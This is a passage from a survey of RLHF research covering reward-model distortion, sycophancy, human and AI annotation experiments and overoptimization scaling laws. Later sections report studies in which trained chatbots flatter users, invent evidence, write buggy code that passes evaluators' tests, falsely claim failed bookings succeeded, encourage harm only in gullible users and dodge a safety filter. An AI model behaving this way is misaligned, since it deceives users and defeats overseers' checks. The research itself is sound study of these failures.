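Gölz, Haghtalab and Yang (2025), in *Distortion of AI Alignment*, worked out how large the loss can be. They define a method's distortion as the worst-case ratio of the best possible chatbot's average usefulness to that of the chatbot the method produces. A distortion of 1 is perfect, and 2 means people might get only half the usefulness available.

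In Gölz and colleagues' model, each answer has a usefulness u between 0 and 1 for each person, and people choose between answers according to the Bradley–Terry model. A person picks A over B with probability σ(k × (u(A) − u(B))), where k measures how reliably people choose the answer that is more useful to them. (They write k as β, but it is unrelated to the KL penalty.) At k = 5, a person for whom u(A) = 1 and u(B) = 0 picks A 99% of the time.

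Random choices carry some information about how strongly people feel, since people pick the better answer more consistently when more is at stake. If one person repeated each comparison many times, a developer could recover that person's values, apart from a constant. But the developer usually has only a few choices from each of many people. The logistic curve also flattens out as differences in usefulness grow. At k = 5, a difference of 0.2 produces a 73% win rate, and a difference five times as large raises it only to 99%.

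Suppose about 20% of people value one answer at 1 and all the others at 0, while the remaining 80% value that answer at 0 and the others at 0.1. At k = 5, every comparison comes out close to 50–50, so no answer looks better than another in the data. Yet the first answer is worth 0.20 on average and the others 0.08. Gölz and colleagues prove that when each person supplies one comparison, no method can guarantee a distortion below about k/2 for large k, or 2.5 at k = 5, even with unlimited data.

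The standard method, with or without DPO's shortcut, has a weaker guarantee. If the developer sets no limit on drift from the starting model, the method's distortion at k = 5 is at most 6.4. With a limit, the worst case grows exponentially with k. In the example behind this result, annotators mostly compare two answers with a third that the starting model almost never gives. They rarely compare the first two with each other, though these are the only answers the chatbot can realistically choose between. The reward model sacrifices accuracy on that rare comparison to fit the common ones.

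Nash learning from human feedback, an alternative that other researchers proposed, achieves the best possible guarantee in all of these settings. It searches for a chatbot that no permitted rival would beat in more than half of comparisons, on average, rather than relying on a single score.

These are worst cases, and the result doesn't show that Nash learning gives better answers on ordinary data. The analysis also treats each prompt separately, so it ignores errors a network makes when generalising from one prompt to another. The exponential result holds only when the compared answers differ greatly from what the starting model would write. Gölz and colleagues leave open how the standard method fares when annotators compare the starting model's own answers, as they often do. The danger is more relevant to developers who reuse public datasets of answers from other models.

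### Qualities that annotators cannot see

Some of what people value never affects the comparisons. An annotator who cannot check citations can't favor an answer because its citation is correct. Training may still change how often citations are correct. *How RLHF Amplifies Sycophancy* (Shapira, Benadè and Procaccia, 2026) proves that, after ideal training, the average level of any feature of an answer changes by its covariance with e^(r/β) among the starting model's answers, divided by Z. Here r is the reward score, β sets how strongly training keeps the model close to its starting point, and Z is the average of e^(r/β) over the starting model's answers. Correct citations therefore become more common if they tend to occur in answers that score highly for other reasons, and rarer if they tend to occur in low-scoring answers.

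Suppose half of the starting model's answers sound confident and half sound hesitant. The citations are correct in 40% of the confident answers and 80% of the hesitant ones, or 60% overall. Annotators can't check the citations, and they choose confident answers over hesitant ones 55% of the time. At β = 0.1, the share of confident answers rises to 88% and the share of answers with correct citations falls to 45%, although no annotator marked an answer down for a correct citation. If correct citations had been equally common in both groups, their share would have stayed at 60%.

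Leaving a valued quality out of the score is therefore harmless only if that quality is unrelated to what the score measures, or rises with it. A developer can't confirm this from the comparisons, which contain no information about the missing quality.

### How a lean towards agreement grows

Shapira and colleagues use the same theorem to explain why sycophancy often increases after preference training. They define sycophancy as endorsing a false belief that the user has stated or implied. Under gentle training, sycophancy on a prompt rises if agreeing answers have a higher average score than correcting ones. Under strong training, the highest scores matter more, so a few agreeing answers with exceptionally high scores can increase sycophancy even if agreeing answers score lower on average.

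Agreeing answers get their lead in average score from the annotators' choices. If those choices fit the Bradley–Terry model, agreeing answers have a higher average score than correcting answers exactly when their average log-odds of being preferred is positive. Agreeing answers can win most pairs and still have a lower average score. For example, if they win nine pairs by 55 to 45 and lose the tenth by 10 to 90, their average log-odds is slightly negative, and gentle training reduces sycophancy. If the choices don't fit the Bradley–Terry model, the conclusion still holds as long as the annotators' bias is large enough compared with the reward model's errors.

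The same thing happens without further training if a developer has the model write several answers and shows the user the one with the highest score. In the brain example, the user sees the correcting answer only if every attempt is a correcting one. If the model is equally likely to write either answer, the user sees the agreeing answer 75% of the time with two attempts and 94% with four. A lead of 0.01 would have the same effect as a lead of 0.20, because only the order of the scores matters.

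Shapira and colleagues tested whether real reward models have this bias. They added a user's mistaken belief to each of a set of factual questions. For each prompt, they had a model write 64 answers endorsing the mistake and 64 correcting it, then scored them with publicly available reward models. The endorsing answers scored higher on average for roughly 30–40% of prompts. On those prompts, picking the highest-scoring of several answers increased sycophancy, and picking from more answers increased it further. On the other prompts, the same procedure made the model correct the user more often. Preference training can therefore amplify either honesty or flattery, depending on which scores higher for a given prompt.

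Shapira and colleagues also propose subtracting a penalty from the score of any answer that endorses a false belief. They calculate the smallest change to the trained chatbot that keeps sycophancy from rising above its starting level. In the brain example, a penalty of 0.20 would exactly cancel the lead and return the chatbot to 50% agreement. The penalty would not make the chatbot less sycophantic than the starting model. It also requires a reliable way to detect both the false belief and the endorsement, and a chatbot in training might learn wording that the detector misses. They did not test their version, though they cite earlier experiments in which a simpler penalty worked.

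Their theory assumes unlimited comparisons and perfect optimisation, so real systems may deviate from it. How a chatbot behaves when it exploits errors in a reward model is a separate problem, which researchers have studied mainly by experiment.

Shapira and colleagues also conjecture, but did not test, that the bias will be stronger if the person who wrote the prompt judges the answers. A user who believes the 10% claim may choose the agreeing answer because it seems correct, while an independent annotator is less likely to share the mistake. If so, training on users' thumbs-up or thumbs-down ratings and side-by-side choices would produce more sycophancy than training on annotators' judgments of the same answers.

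## Experiments on collecting judgments

The formulas in the previous section take the annotators' choices as given. Christiano and colleagues chose comparisons mainly because they found people more consistent at comparing than at scoring. *When Generic Prompt Improvements Hurt* (2026) gives the usual explanation, that picking the better of two answers is mentally simpler than scoring one. Other researchers have tested this claim by asking people to both compare and score the same material, and the results only partly support it.

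### Do people agree more when they compare?

Kreutzer, Uyheng and Riezler (2018), in *Reliability and Learnability of Human Bandit Feedback for Sequence-to-Sequence Reinforcement Learning*, ran an early test on machine translations of TED talks from German into English. An earlier attempt to train a translation system for online shopping on 148,000 user ratings, given on a five-star scale, had produced disappointing results, and unreliable ratings were the suspected cause. In the new study, 16 university students scored 800 translations from 1 to 5, and 14 chose between the same translations in 400 pairs.

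Students agreed with each other about equally whether they rated translations or compared them. Krippendorff's alpha, which is 1 for perfect agreement and 0 for the level expected by chance, was 0.231 for ratings and 0.239 for comparisons. Adjusting each student's scores for harsh or lenient marking raised alpha for ratings to 0.282, which was not significantly different from the result for comparisons. Students who saw the same items twice were somewhat more consistent with themselves when comparing (0.51 against 0.40), but with so few people this could be chance. Students also found comparing slightly easier, scoring it 5.7 on a ten-point scale of ease, against 4.8 for rating. They found it hard to weigh different kinds of error against each other when rating, and to choose between translations that were similar or equally bad when comparing. Kreutzer and colleagues had picked pairs that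 differed widely on an automatic quality measure, so if anything the design favoured comparisons.

The reward model trained on the ratings was also better. Its scores had a correlation of 0.22 with how closely new translations matched a human reference, compared with 0.13 for a Bradley–Terry model trained on the comparisons. Training the translation system with the ratings-based model raised its BLEU score, a measure of overlap with human translations, from 27.0 to 28.1, while training it with the comparison-based model raised the score to 27.8.

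This result is eight years old and comes from students judging single sentences. Song, Riley and colleagues (2025), in *Enhancing Human Evaluation in Machine Translation with Comparative Judgment*, repeated the test with professional translators. They had the same three people judge each translation in all three formats: marking errors in one translation at a time, choosing the better of two, and marking errors in two shown side by side. Zhao, Lin and colleagues (2026), in *Preferences Order, Ratings Anchor*, had experts both rate and compare 150 Chinese paintings. They measured agreement with Kendall's W, which is 1 when all judges produce the same ranking.

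| Study | Material | Judges | Measure | Judged singly | Compared |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Kreutzer and colleagues | German–English translations | 16 rating, 14 comparing | Alpha | 0.231, or 0.282 adjusted | 0.239 |
| Song and colleagues | Chinese–English translations | 8, with 3 per item | Alpha | 0.218 | 0.238, or 0.251 with errors marked |
| Song and colleagues | English–German translations | 10, with 3 per item | Alpha | 0.235 | 0.240, or 0.359 with errors marked |
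| Zhao and colleagues | Chinese paintings | 15, with 5 per painting | Kendall's W | 0.697 | 0.795 |

In the translation studies, asking translators only to choose the better version barely improved agreement. Agreement improved more when they saw two versions together and marked the errors in each. When two Chinese–English translations contained the same mistake, translators marked it at the same place in both versions 27% of the time if they saw them separately and 68% of the time if they saw them together. A second answer therefore seems to help mainly by making errors easier to spot, and much of the information about those errors is lost when translators only choose the better version. However, choosing costs about a third less than marking errors in single translations.

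Comparisons outperformed ratings most clearly for paintings. Each expert saw a painting in about 24 comparisons for each quality but rated it only once. That difference alone would favour comparisons, but they still did better when Zhao and colleagues equalised the number of judgments. The gap tended to be larger for more subjective qualities, such as artistic conception. The team still needed ratings to put the results on a meaningful scale, because experts compared paintings only within a category.

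### When the two methods conflict

Ratings and comparisons might favour different answers even if both methods are equally reliable. Bansal, Dang and Grover (2023), in *Peering Through Preferences*, collected ratings from 1 to 7 and separate comparisons for answers that a small chatbot had written. They converted the ratings into comparisons, so that a 5 beat a 4 and two 5s tied. The converted ratings matched the direct comparisons for only 41% of the 500 pairs that people judged and 42% of the 42,000 pairs that GPT-3.5 judged.

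Most of the mismatches involved a tie. In 45% of the human pairs, one method produced a tie and the other a winner. The two methods picked opposite winners in 14% of pairs, or about a third of the pairs in which both picked a winner.

Some of the conflict between ratings and comparisons is ordinary disagreement between people. When Bansal and colleagues checked one annotator's comparisons against the majority of three others, giving half credit if only one side declared a tie, agreement was 62.7%. Agreement between ratings and comparisons, scored by the same rule, is about 63%. The two calculations do not use identical samples, but on these numbers, switching between ratings and comparisons causes little more conflict than switching annotators.

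The format of the labels did matter when the team used them. The team trained one reward model on GPT-3.5's ratings and another on its comparisons, then used each to pick the best of 64 answers. When people compared the results with a reference model's answers, those picked by the comparison-trained model won 45.1% of the time and those picked by the rating-trained model won 39.2%. Without selection, the win rate was 33.9%. When people rated the answers instead, the two reward models produced about equal gains. A developer who both trains and tests with comparisons may therefore overestimate their advantage over ratings.

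### Using ratings and comparisons together

*HelpSteer2-Preference* (Wang, Bukharin and colleagues, 2024) was the first paper to compare regression and Bradley–Terry reward models on matched data. Three to five annotators rated both answers in each pair, then said which was better and whether it was slightly better, better or much better. The preferences had a correlation of 0.90 with the difference in helpfulness ratings. But when two answers had the same helpfulness rating, annotators still consistently preferred one of them in 45.5% of cases.

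The team tested the reward models on RewardBench, a set of 2,985 prompts, each with a better and a worse answer. A model is correct when it scores the better answer higher.

| Training method | RewardBench score |
|---|---|
| Bradley–Terry, wins and losses only | 91.5 |
| Bradley–Terry, weighted by strength of preference | 92.7 |
| Regression on helpfulness ratings | 93.0 |
| Regression first, then weighted Bradley–Terry | 93.7 |

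The weighted version multiplies the usual loss by the strength of preference, m, which is 1, 2 or 3:

−m log σ(r(winner) − r(loser))

A pair that annotators called "much better" has three times the influence of a "slightly better" pair. This weighting nearly closed the gap with regression, and a final adjustment to the combined model raised its score to 94.1. Adding comparisons without their strength ratings to the regression model did not improve it. Wang and colleagues concluded that the format matters less than whether training uses everything the annotators recorded. Lambert notes that developers in other projects have collected graded preferences and then reduced them to wins and losses.

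In *Beyond Ordinal Preferences*, Whitfill and Slocum (2025) ask annotators how much they would pay to replace one chatbot answer with another. Suppose one version of a chatbot corrects a dangerous medical error on one prompt, while another has nicer wording on two. Counting wins favours the second version by two to one. Whitfill and Slocum prove that no method using only wins and losses can always identify the version a developer would prefer, because wins and losses don't show how much each prompt matters.

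Researchers collected more than 25,000 judgments in which annotators stated a price, and annotators said these took 6–10% longer than plain choices. In one test, annotators compared two models that differed on only three prompts and said which they preferred overall. Training on the stated prices selected that model 90% of the time, compared with 83% for training on wins and losses. Nobody paid real money, so the prices may not reflect what people would give up. In a fuller training run, the price-based method picked the preferred answer about as often as the win-loss method (51.6% compared with 51.1%), but it did better on the answers that people had valued more.

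### What sways human judges

People's ratings of an answer reflect more than its accuracy. In *Human Feedback is not Gold Standard*, Hosking, Blunsom and Bartolo (2023) had one group of crowdworkers rate the overall quality of answers from 1 to 5 and another group mark specific errors. Refusing a reasonable request lowered the quality rating most, while factual errors lowered it much less. Agreement was also lowest for factual errors, at 0.64, compared with 0.94 for refusals.

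Hosking and colleagues studied tone by instructing models to answer either authoritatively or cautiously. Rated quality correlated with perceived assertiveness at 0.68 and with complexity of language at 0.53. These correlations alone don't show that tone caused the higher ratings, since good answers may also sound more confident. The researchers therefore checked a sample for errors themselves. Crowdworkers missed factual errors in general, but they missed more in the assertive answers. They also thought the cautious answers contained more factual errors than ordinary ones, although the cautious answers contained fewer.

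People's general impression of an answer can affect how they judge its details. Hosking and colleagues showed crowdworkers an answer written for a different prompt and told them to judge its factual accuracy regardless of the request. The crowdworkers still marked it down for accuracy as well as relevance.

Answer length has a large effect on reward models, even when annotators seem to favour longer answers only slightly. In *A Long Way to Go*, Singhal, Xu and colleagues (2023) studied three datasets in which the preferred answer was slightly more likely to be the longer one. On WebGPT, a set of human comparisons of long answers to questions, training a chatbot against the reward model more than doubled the average length of its answers. Among answers of similar length, only 2% of the gain in reward remained. The figure was 27% for a set of artificially generated conversations and 53% for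 technical questions labelled by upvotes.

Singhal and colleagues then replaced the reward model with a formula that measured only length:

R = 1 − |length/L − 1|

The reward is highest when the answer is the target length, L. On WebGPT, AI graders preferred the resulting answers to the starting model's 56% of the time, compared with 58% for answers from a model trained with the real reward model. On the artificial conversations, the length formula did slightly better, at 64% compared with 63%. The AI graders may favour length, and longer answers are sometimes more informative. But when the team balanced the WebGPT comparisons by length, the reward model's accuracy fell from 61.5% to 52.6%, little better than guessing. The size of the problem depends on the data, and Bansal and colleagues found no clear difference in length between preferred and rejected answers in their data.

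Whitfill and Slocum sorted pairs of answers by whether they differed in style or substance. The model trained on plain wins and losses did better on the stylistic pairs (66.7% against 55.6%), while the one trained on prices did slightly better on the substantive pairs.

Judges also favour what matches their own views. In *Fine-tuning language models to find agreement among humans with diverse preferences* (2022), Bakker, Chadwick and colleagues asked small groups in Britain for their opinions on political questions, then had a model write statements each group might agree on. People whose opinions were left out of the model's input were more likely to reject its statement. Favouring one's own view is reasonable on a political question, though not on a factual one. The researchers gave their reward model each person's opinion so it could predict that person's response to a statement.

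Expert raters can also be biased towards their own ideas. In *Thousands of scientists find AI rarely says no in science*, Bao, Wu and colleagues (2026) asked scientists to rate AI-generated hypotheses about puzzles from their own papers, and analysed 25,139 sets of ratings from 5,259 people. Scientists were more willing to pursue hypotheses that resembled their own. They also rated them as more probable, by about 0.34 points out of 9 for an increase of 0.1 in similarity, where 1 means identical. They rated similar hypotheses as less novel, so they did not score them higher on every measure. Some of the effect may be sound judgment, since the scientists presumably had good reasons for their original hypotheses.

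### How AI graders came to supply labels

Human judgments are expensive, so researchers asked whether a language model could make them instead. In 2022, Anthropic researchers introduced reinforcement learning from AI feedback, which automates the annotators' step. Bansal and colleagues, for example, gave GPT-3.5 an instruction and an answer, and asked for a score from 1 to 7 based on accuracy, coherence and harmlessness. For comparisons, they showed it two answers in both orders and recorded a tie if its choice changed with the order. They paid $150 for 24,600 ratings and $600 for 46,500 comparisons. They also collected about 6,000 human judgments, but did not train on them because expanding that set would have cost too much.

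GPT-3.5 agreed with the majority of three people 60.5% of the time, compared with 62.7% for a fourth person. This made AI labels look like good value for money, though the small gap partly reflects how often people disagreed with each other.

Newer studies conflict on whether AI graders should score replies separately or compare them. In *Diagnosing and Repairing Persona Collapse in LLM Advice* (2026), two AI graders judged six candidate replies to each of 300 situations. They agreed on which of two replies was better 75% of the time when they scored replies separately and 88% of the time when they compared them. Comparisons also matched the majority of human judges more often than separate scores did, 73% of the time versus 63–69%.

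Comparing answers can make graders more sensitive to irrelevant features than scoring each answer separately. In *Pairwise or Pointwise?*, Tripathi, Wadhwa and colleagues (2025) used four open models with 3 to 72 billion parameters as graders. They recorded which of two answers a grader preferred, then rewrote the losing answer to be more confident, wordier or more flattering. The graders switched to the rewritten answer in about 35% of comparisons, but when they scored the answers separately, the preference flipped 9% of the time. All three kinds of rewriting had about the same effect.

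Separate scores may be stable partly because they barely vary. In another test, Tripathi and colleagues used pairs of answers that followed the instructions equally well. Graders correctly gave both answers the same score 85–93% of the time, but declared a tie in only 2–7% of direct comparisons. A grader that gave every answer the same score would also pass this test. *Evaluating LLMs as Judges of Counterspeech Quality Against Online Hate Speech* (2026) found that many models gave every reply to hateful posts the same score, so their scores could not identify the better reply. Overall, the study found no significant difference between the two methods in how well graders agreed with people. When a model did vary its scores, scoring could be clearly better. For example, Qwen 2.5 72B's agreement with people on coherence was 0.35 with scores and 0.25 with comparisons.

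Bao and colleagues found the same bunching on harder material. AI graders put nearly every scientific hypothesis in the upper middle of the scale, while experts gave weak ones low scores. No grader's scores correlated with the experts' above 0.35. When asked which of two hypotheses was more novel, the graders were 53–61% accurate, but their choices shifted when the researchers reworded the question without changing its meaning. The graders also rated AI-generated hypotheses as more novel than the scientists' own, which the expert ratings did not support. Gemini 2.5 Flash gave the AI-generated hypotheses an average of 6.7 and the scientists' 4.4.

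Order affects AI graders much more than people. The human annotators in Wang and colleagues' study preferred the second answer in 41.6% of pairs and the first in 36.5%, a gap of about five points. Wang and colleagues cite earlier measurements of order effects between 25% and 75% for GPT-4 and Claude. Showing each pair in both orders, as Bansal and colleagues did, removes much of this problem but requires twice as many judgments. It doesn't reduce a preference for confident or wordy answers, because that preference is the same in either order.

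### Testing the reward models

RewardBench lets developers test a reward model before using it, but its answer key has the same weaknesses as any other set of labels. Wang and colleagues noticed that their best model scored 85.7 on the benchmark's hard chat questions, while Skywork-Reward-Gemma-2-27B scored 91.4. The two models were within 2.2 points of each other on the questions that people had labelled, but Skywork led by 11 to 19 points on those that GPT-4 had labelled. Skywork's training data included GPT-4's judgments, so it had probably learned GPT-4's preferences, which the benchmark counted as accuracy.

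RewardBench 2, released in 2025, is a harder successor to RewardBench. In most of its questions, the reward model must pick the best of four answers instead of two, which lowers the score for guessing from 50% to 25%. But a benchmark measures only the kinds of judgment it contains. Bao and colleagues tested three top reward models from the RewardBench rankings on 5,000 pairs of hypotheses that scientists had rated for novelty, and all three performed close to chance. A 14-billion-parameter model that the team trained on the scientists' preferences did much better and matched the experts more closely than reviewers matched one another. A developer whose users ask specialised questions may therefore gain more from a modest amount of expert data than from choosing the top model in a general ranking.

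### Agreement and usefulness

Most of these experiments measure how consistently judges respond, and developers can raise that figure without improving any judgment. In Wang and colleagues' data, agreement on preferences started at a weighted kappa of 0.489, where 1 is perfect agreement and 0 is chance. The team then kept the three most similar judgments of each pair and dropped the 10% of pairs on which even those were far apart, which raised the figure to 0.843. Removing another 22% with no clear winner raised it to 0.878. This is a sensible way to clean training data, but the final figure describes pairs selected for agreement. It is little guide to the disputed pairs, and a deployed chatbot still has to handle cases like those.

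Judges can also agree and be wrong, as Hosking and colleagues found when they checked confident answers for errors. They could check the answers against facts, and Kreutzer and colleagues could compare translations with human ones, but much of what people ask a chatbot has no such reference. One assumption behind reward models, according to Lambert and colleagues, is that a higher score corresponds to better behaviour. Agreement between judges cannot test this assumption, which would require following people after they had used the answers.

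## Laboratory experiments on optimising an imperfect reward

Researchers can test a reward on tasks where they know or can define the right answer. They use a proxy signal to train a model or select answers, then measure how the quality they care about changed.

### A reward model in place of people

Gao, Schulman and Hilton (2022), in *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization*, treated the scores of one large reward model as the truth. This "gold" model, OpenAI's InstructGPT reward model with 6 billion parameters, labelled 100,000 pairs of answers, always marking the higher-scoring one as the winner. The team used 90% of these labels to train proxy reward models with 3 million to 3 billion parameters. They then optimised a chatbot against each proxy and tracked both the proxy and gold scores. Doing this with human judges would have been far too expensive.

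Researchers optimised the proxy score by reinforcement learning and, separately, by best-of-n selection, in which the chatbot writes n answers and the one with the highest proxy score is selected. Under both methods, the proxy score went up, while the gold score rose and then fell.

The team measured how far each method had moved from the starting model by d, the square root of the KL divergence. For best-of-n selection, the KL divergence is log n − (n − 1)/n, so it grows slowly with the number of answers. These formulas fitted the gold score, R, counted from the starting model's average:

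Best-of-n selection: R = d(α − βd)

Reinforcement learning: R = d(α − β log d)

Here α sets the early gains and β sets how quickly the proxy's errors eat into them. Both depend on the proxy, and the researchers had to estimate them from data. The best-of-n curve peaks at d = α/(2β), and at twice that distance the whole gain has gone. With the invented values α = 1 and β = 0.25, it looks like this:

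| Answers to choose from | KL divergence | d | Gold score |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| 4 | 0.64 | 0.80 | 0.64 |
| 16 | 1.84 | 1.35 | 0.90 |
| 148 | 4.00 | 2.00 | 1.00 |
| 1,000 | 5.91 | 2.43 | 0.95 |
| 60,000 | 10.00 | 3.16 | 0.66 |

Most of the benefit comes from the first few answers, and choosing from 60,000 is hardly better than choosing from four. The reinforcement learning curve peaks at d = e^(α/β − 1). Its formula implies an infinitely steep rise at d = 0, so it is probably inaccurate very close to the starting model.

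Gao and colleagues chose the best-of-n formula after seeing results for up to 1,000 answers, then confirmed its prediction for up to 60,000. Reinforcement learning used much more KL divergence than best-of-n selection for the same improvement, so d can't be used to compare the two methods. When the team compared them by proxy score instead, the methods looked more alike, and reinforcement learning reached a higher peak gold score.

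Gao and colleagues attribute the fall mainly to answers unlike those the proxy was trained on. If longer answers were always better in the training data, for example, the proxy may keep rewarding length after it stops helping. Random error in the proxy cannot explain the fall. Suppose the proxy score is the gold score plus independent noise, and the gold score and the noise follow bell curves with the same variance. Picking answers that score 2 points higher on the proxy then raises the gold score by 1 point on average, so the noise halves the gain but does not reverse it.

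Larger proxies had a lower β, so optimisation did less damage. Training proxies on more comparisons also helped, though those trained on fewer than about 2,000 were barely better than chance. The team tried only two sizes of chatbot. The larger one gained less from the training, but its performance peaked at almost the same distance as the smaller one's.

These curves show the gap between a reward model and its labels, but not any gap between the labels and what people need, because the experiment defined the labels as correct. Both gaps affect a chatbot trained on human judgments.

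### Do the curves hold for newer methods and models?

DPO has no separate reward model to exploit, but it still overoptimises. *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization in Direct Alignment Algorithms* (2024) used GPT-4's preferences in place of a gold score and found that Gao and colleagues' reinforcement learning formula fitted DPO and similar methods well, with half the error of a quadratic curve in the KL divergence. A quadratic in d, the shape of the best-of-n formula, fitted about equally well, so these results don't favour either of the original formulas. Correcting the training objective for answer length did not stop overoptimisation and may have made it worse.

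Aouad, El Gadarri and Farias (2026), in *Revisiting scaling laws for reward optimization*, repeated the gold-model design with newer and larger models. A 70-billion-parameter reward model supplied up to 300,000 labels, and the proxies were Qwen3 models with 0.6 to 4 billion parameters. Gao and colleagues had found no clean rule for how the height of the peak depends on the number of comparisons, M. Aouad and colleagues examined that relationship without refitting the two formulas.

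Their answer is that the peak grows roughly with √(log M). The reasoning starts from a simpler problem, picking the best of several random draws from a bell curve. The best of 100 draws is on average about 2.5 standard deviations above the mean, and the best of 10,000 only about 3.9. M comparisons cover at most 2M answers, so they can't help a developer find anything better than the best of those. Choosing the best of n answers also costs a KL divergence of about log n. The achievable gain is therefore limited by whichever is smaller, the KL divergence K or the logarithm of the amount of data:

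gain ≤ σ√(2 × min{K, log(1 + 2pM)})

In this formula, σ is the spread of true quality among answers, and p is the share of all answers that are relevant to a given prompt. The formula implies that the amount of drift a developer allows the chatbot should grow only in proportion to the logarithm of the number of comparisons. Going from 600 comparisons to 300,000 roughly doubles that logarithm.

With the smallest proxy, √(log M) explained 99.2% of the variation in peak gold score, compared with 80.3% for √M and 57.1% for M. Log M explained 99.0%, and the team could distinguish it from √(log M) only with larger proxies and noiseless labels. They found each peak by looking at the gold score, which a real developer can't do. They selected or reweighted stored answers rather than training a chatbot, so the rule for setting K still needs to be tested in training.

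The survey *Reward Hacking in the Era of Large Models* (2026) reports a proof that improvement followed by decline is inevitable for a broad class of best-of-n selection methods.

### Sycophancy in the comparisons

Gold-model experiments study arbitrary errors in a reward model, but in *Towards Understanding Sycophancy in Language Models*, Sharma, Tong and colleagues (2023) looked for a specific one, sycophancy, in real preference data. They had GPT-4 compare 15,000 pairs of answers from Anthropic's HH-RLHF dataset on 23 features, such as truthfulness and assertiveness, then fitted a statistical model to predict which answer people had preferred. Matching the user's beliefs and biases was one of the best predictors. People also tended to prefer more truthful answers. No single feature changed an answer's chance of being preferred by more than about six percentage points.

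However, agreeing with a user who is right is not a fault. *From Preference Data to Personalization* (Bhattacharjee, Sheynin and colleagues, 2026), a study from Meta, re-examined HH-RLHF along with two other datasets, using an AI grader to judge whether each claim by the user deserved agreement. Crowdworkers labelled HH-RLHF, visitors to a public website voted on answers to their own prompts in Chatbot Arena, and annotators in five countries labelled Community Alignment. The table gives the share of pairs in which the preferred answer was more agreeable minus the share in which it was less agreeable, in percentage points.

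| User's claims | HH-RLHF | Chatbot Arena | Community Alignment |
|---|---|---|---|
| All claims | +10.6 | +8.6 | +1.5 |
| Valid factual claims | +14.5 | +14.2 | +4.1 |
| Contested moral or interpersonal claims | +14.7 | +19.6 | +3.3 |
| Invalid moral or interpersonal claims | +3.4 | +23.4 | −2.3 |

In HH-RLHF, annotators prefer agreement much more strongly when the user is right about a fact than when the user is wrong on a moral or interpersonal matter. This weakens the general claim that annotators teach chatbots to flatter. The Chatbot Arena results are more worrying, because voters favoured agreement most in a category where agreeing was a mistake. Shapira and colleagues conjecture that people favour agreement more when they judge answers to their own prompts. The results fit that conjecture, but the datasets also differ in their prompts and models.

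Even a weak preference can matter, because training can turn a 55-in-100 preference into consistent behaviour. Bhattacharjee and colleagues did not train a model on the data, but Sharma and colleagues tested the reward model that Anthropic had used for Claude 2. Their prompts each had a user state one of 266 misconceptions. The reward model scored a persuasive sycophantic answer above a bare correction 95% of the time. A correction that explained the mistake usually scored above the sycophantic answer, but for the hardest misconceptions the sycophantic answer still scored higher 45% of the time. People without internet access also became less reliable as the misconceptions got harder.

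Optimising against this reward model had mixed effects. Best-of-n selection made the starting model less likely to adopt a user's wrong answer or repeat a user's mistake. Claude 2, however, became more likely during reinforcement learning to repeat users' mistakes and to praise work because the user liked it. It was already sycophantic before that stage, so earlier training must have contributed. Sharma and colleagues also prompted a model to be sycophantic and selected from 4,096 of its answers to each misconception. For the hardest misconceptions, selection with the Claude 2 reward model produced a sycophantic answer about 75% of the time, compared with about 25% for an ideal judge that always preferred the truth.

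### More convincing, but no more correct

In *Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF*, Wen, Zhong and colleagues (2024) tested whether people would notice the errors when a chatbot exploits a reward model's quirks. They trained two models with 7 billion parameters each, one to answer questions about long passages and argue for its answers, and the other to write programs. They paid 35 experienced readers to judge the answers, with three minutes for each, and 10 students with programming experience to judge the programs, with ten minutes for each.

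For the questions, the team used two reward models, one trained on Chatbot Arena votes and one on people's judgments of similar arguments. For programming, they rewarded any program that passed the two simplest tests in a larger set, because a pilot study had found that people mostly wrote a few simple tests.

| Task and reward | Change in approval, percentage points | Wrong outputs approved before training | Wrong outputs approved after training |
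|---|---|---|---|
| Questions, Chatbot Arena votes | +9.4 | 46.7% | 70.2% |
| Questions, judgments of arguments | +6.0 | 41.0% | 65.1% |
| Programs, two simplest tests | +14.3 | 29.6% | 47.9% |

Approval rose in all three cases, while correctness barely changed. The last two columns cover only tasks that the model got wrong both before and after training, so they show that people became worse at spotting errors. The evaluators used the full three minutes on the questions and spent slightly longer on the trained model's programs, so they had not become lazier.

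The trained model invented more plausible evidence and argued more consistently for wrong answers. Its programs were harder to read, so people relied on tests, which the programs tended to pass. One faulty program passed every test its evaluator wrote but only 26.8% of the full test set. The starting model's program for the same problem passed 58.3% of the full set and had a mistake that was much easier to find.

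The reward for programming correlated at 0.59 with the evaluators' judgments, close to the 0.63 between one evaluator and another. A developer who checked only how well the reward predicted people's opinions would have had little reason to worry. More time or expertise might have helped the evaluators, and larger models might behave differently, but this experiment measured the effect on real people.

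### Training on simulated users' approval

Annotators usually reveal little about themselves, so a chatbot can learn what pleases them on average but not what works on a particular person. Users reveal much more. In *On Targeted Manipulation and Deception when Optimizing LLMs for User Feedback*, Williams, Carroll and colleagues (2024) studied the effects of this difference by training chatbots on thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings from users simulated by a language model. After each round of conversations, the team used KTO to fine-tune the chatbot on the conversations with the most positive and most negative ratings.

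In one setting, the chatbot tried to book a ticket with a tool that failed, and the user could not see the failure. Users tended to give a thumbs-down when the chatbot admitted the error, so it learned to claim that the booking had gone through or to suggest that the trip was a bad idea. In another setting, users described temptations such as drug use or violence and rewarded the chatbot for encouraging them. Llama 3 8B had safety training, and its advice in these two settings was almost entirely acceptable at first, but it learned such behaviour within a few rounds.

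Williams and colleagues then changed most of the tempted users so that they rewarded good advice, leaving only 2% who rewarded encouragement of harmful behaviour. Because the two groups rewarded different responses, the chatbot could score highest by telling them apart. It learned to do this, encouraging harmful behaviour in the easily influenced users and giving the rest good advice.

The team made this easier by having the simulator describe easily influenced users, in their backgrounds, as gullible or dependent on the chatbot. The result held when they stopped telling the chatbot that these users were gullible, but real people may give weaker clues. The team also decided in advance which users would reward harm, so the experiment shows what training can do if such users exist, but not how common they are or how they would click. Evidence on reward hacking with real users comes from live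 experiments.

The same behaviour appeared in Gemma 2 models with up to 27 billion parameters. Standard tests for sycophancy and toxicity mostly missed it. When only 2% of users were easily influenced, the chatbot scored no worse on these tests after training than before.

Williams and colleagues tried two safeguards. The first, mixing in ordinary safety data (up to 75% of the total), did little to reduce the harmful advice but improved the chatbot's scores on the standard tests. The second used GPT-4o-mini to remove conversations it flagged as harmful before each round. This often helped, but in the booking task the chatbot stopped falsely claiming that bookings had succeeded and instead steered users away from booking, which the filter was less likely to catch.

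Chatbots can also treat users differently without any such training. Bhattacharjee and colleagues placed a one-paragraph profile of a synthetic user before that user's message, and inappropriate agreement rose in all 14 models they tested. The increase ranged from 0.3 percentage points for Claude 4.6 Opus to 21.4 for GPT-4o Mini and averaged 7.0. Some sycophancy in deployed chatbots may therefore come from stored information about the user rather than from the reward.

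### Limiting drift and combining reward models

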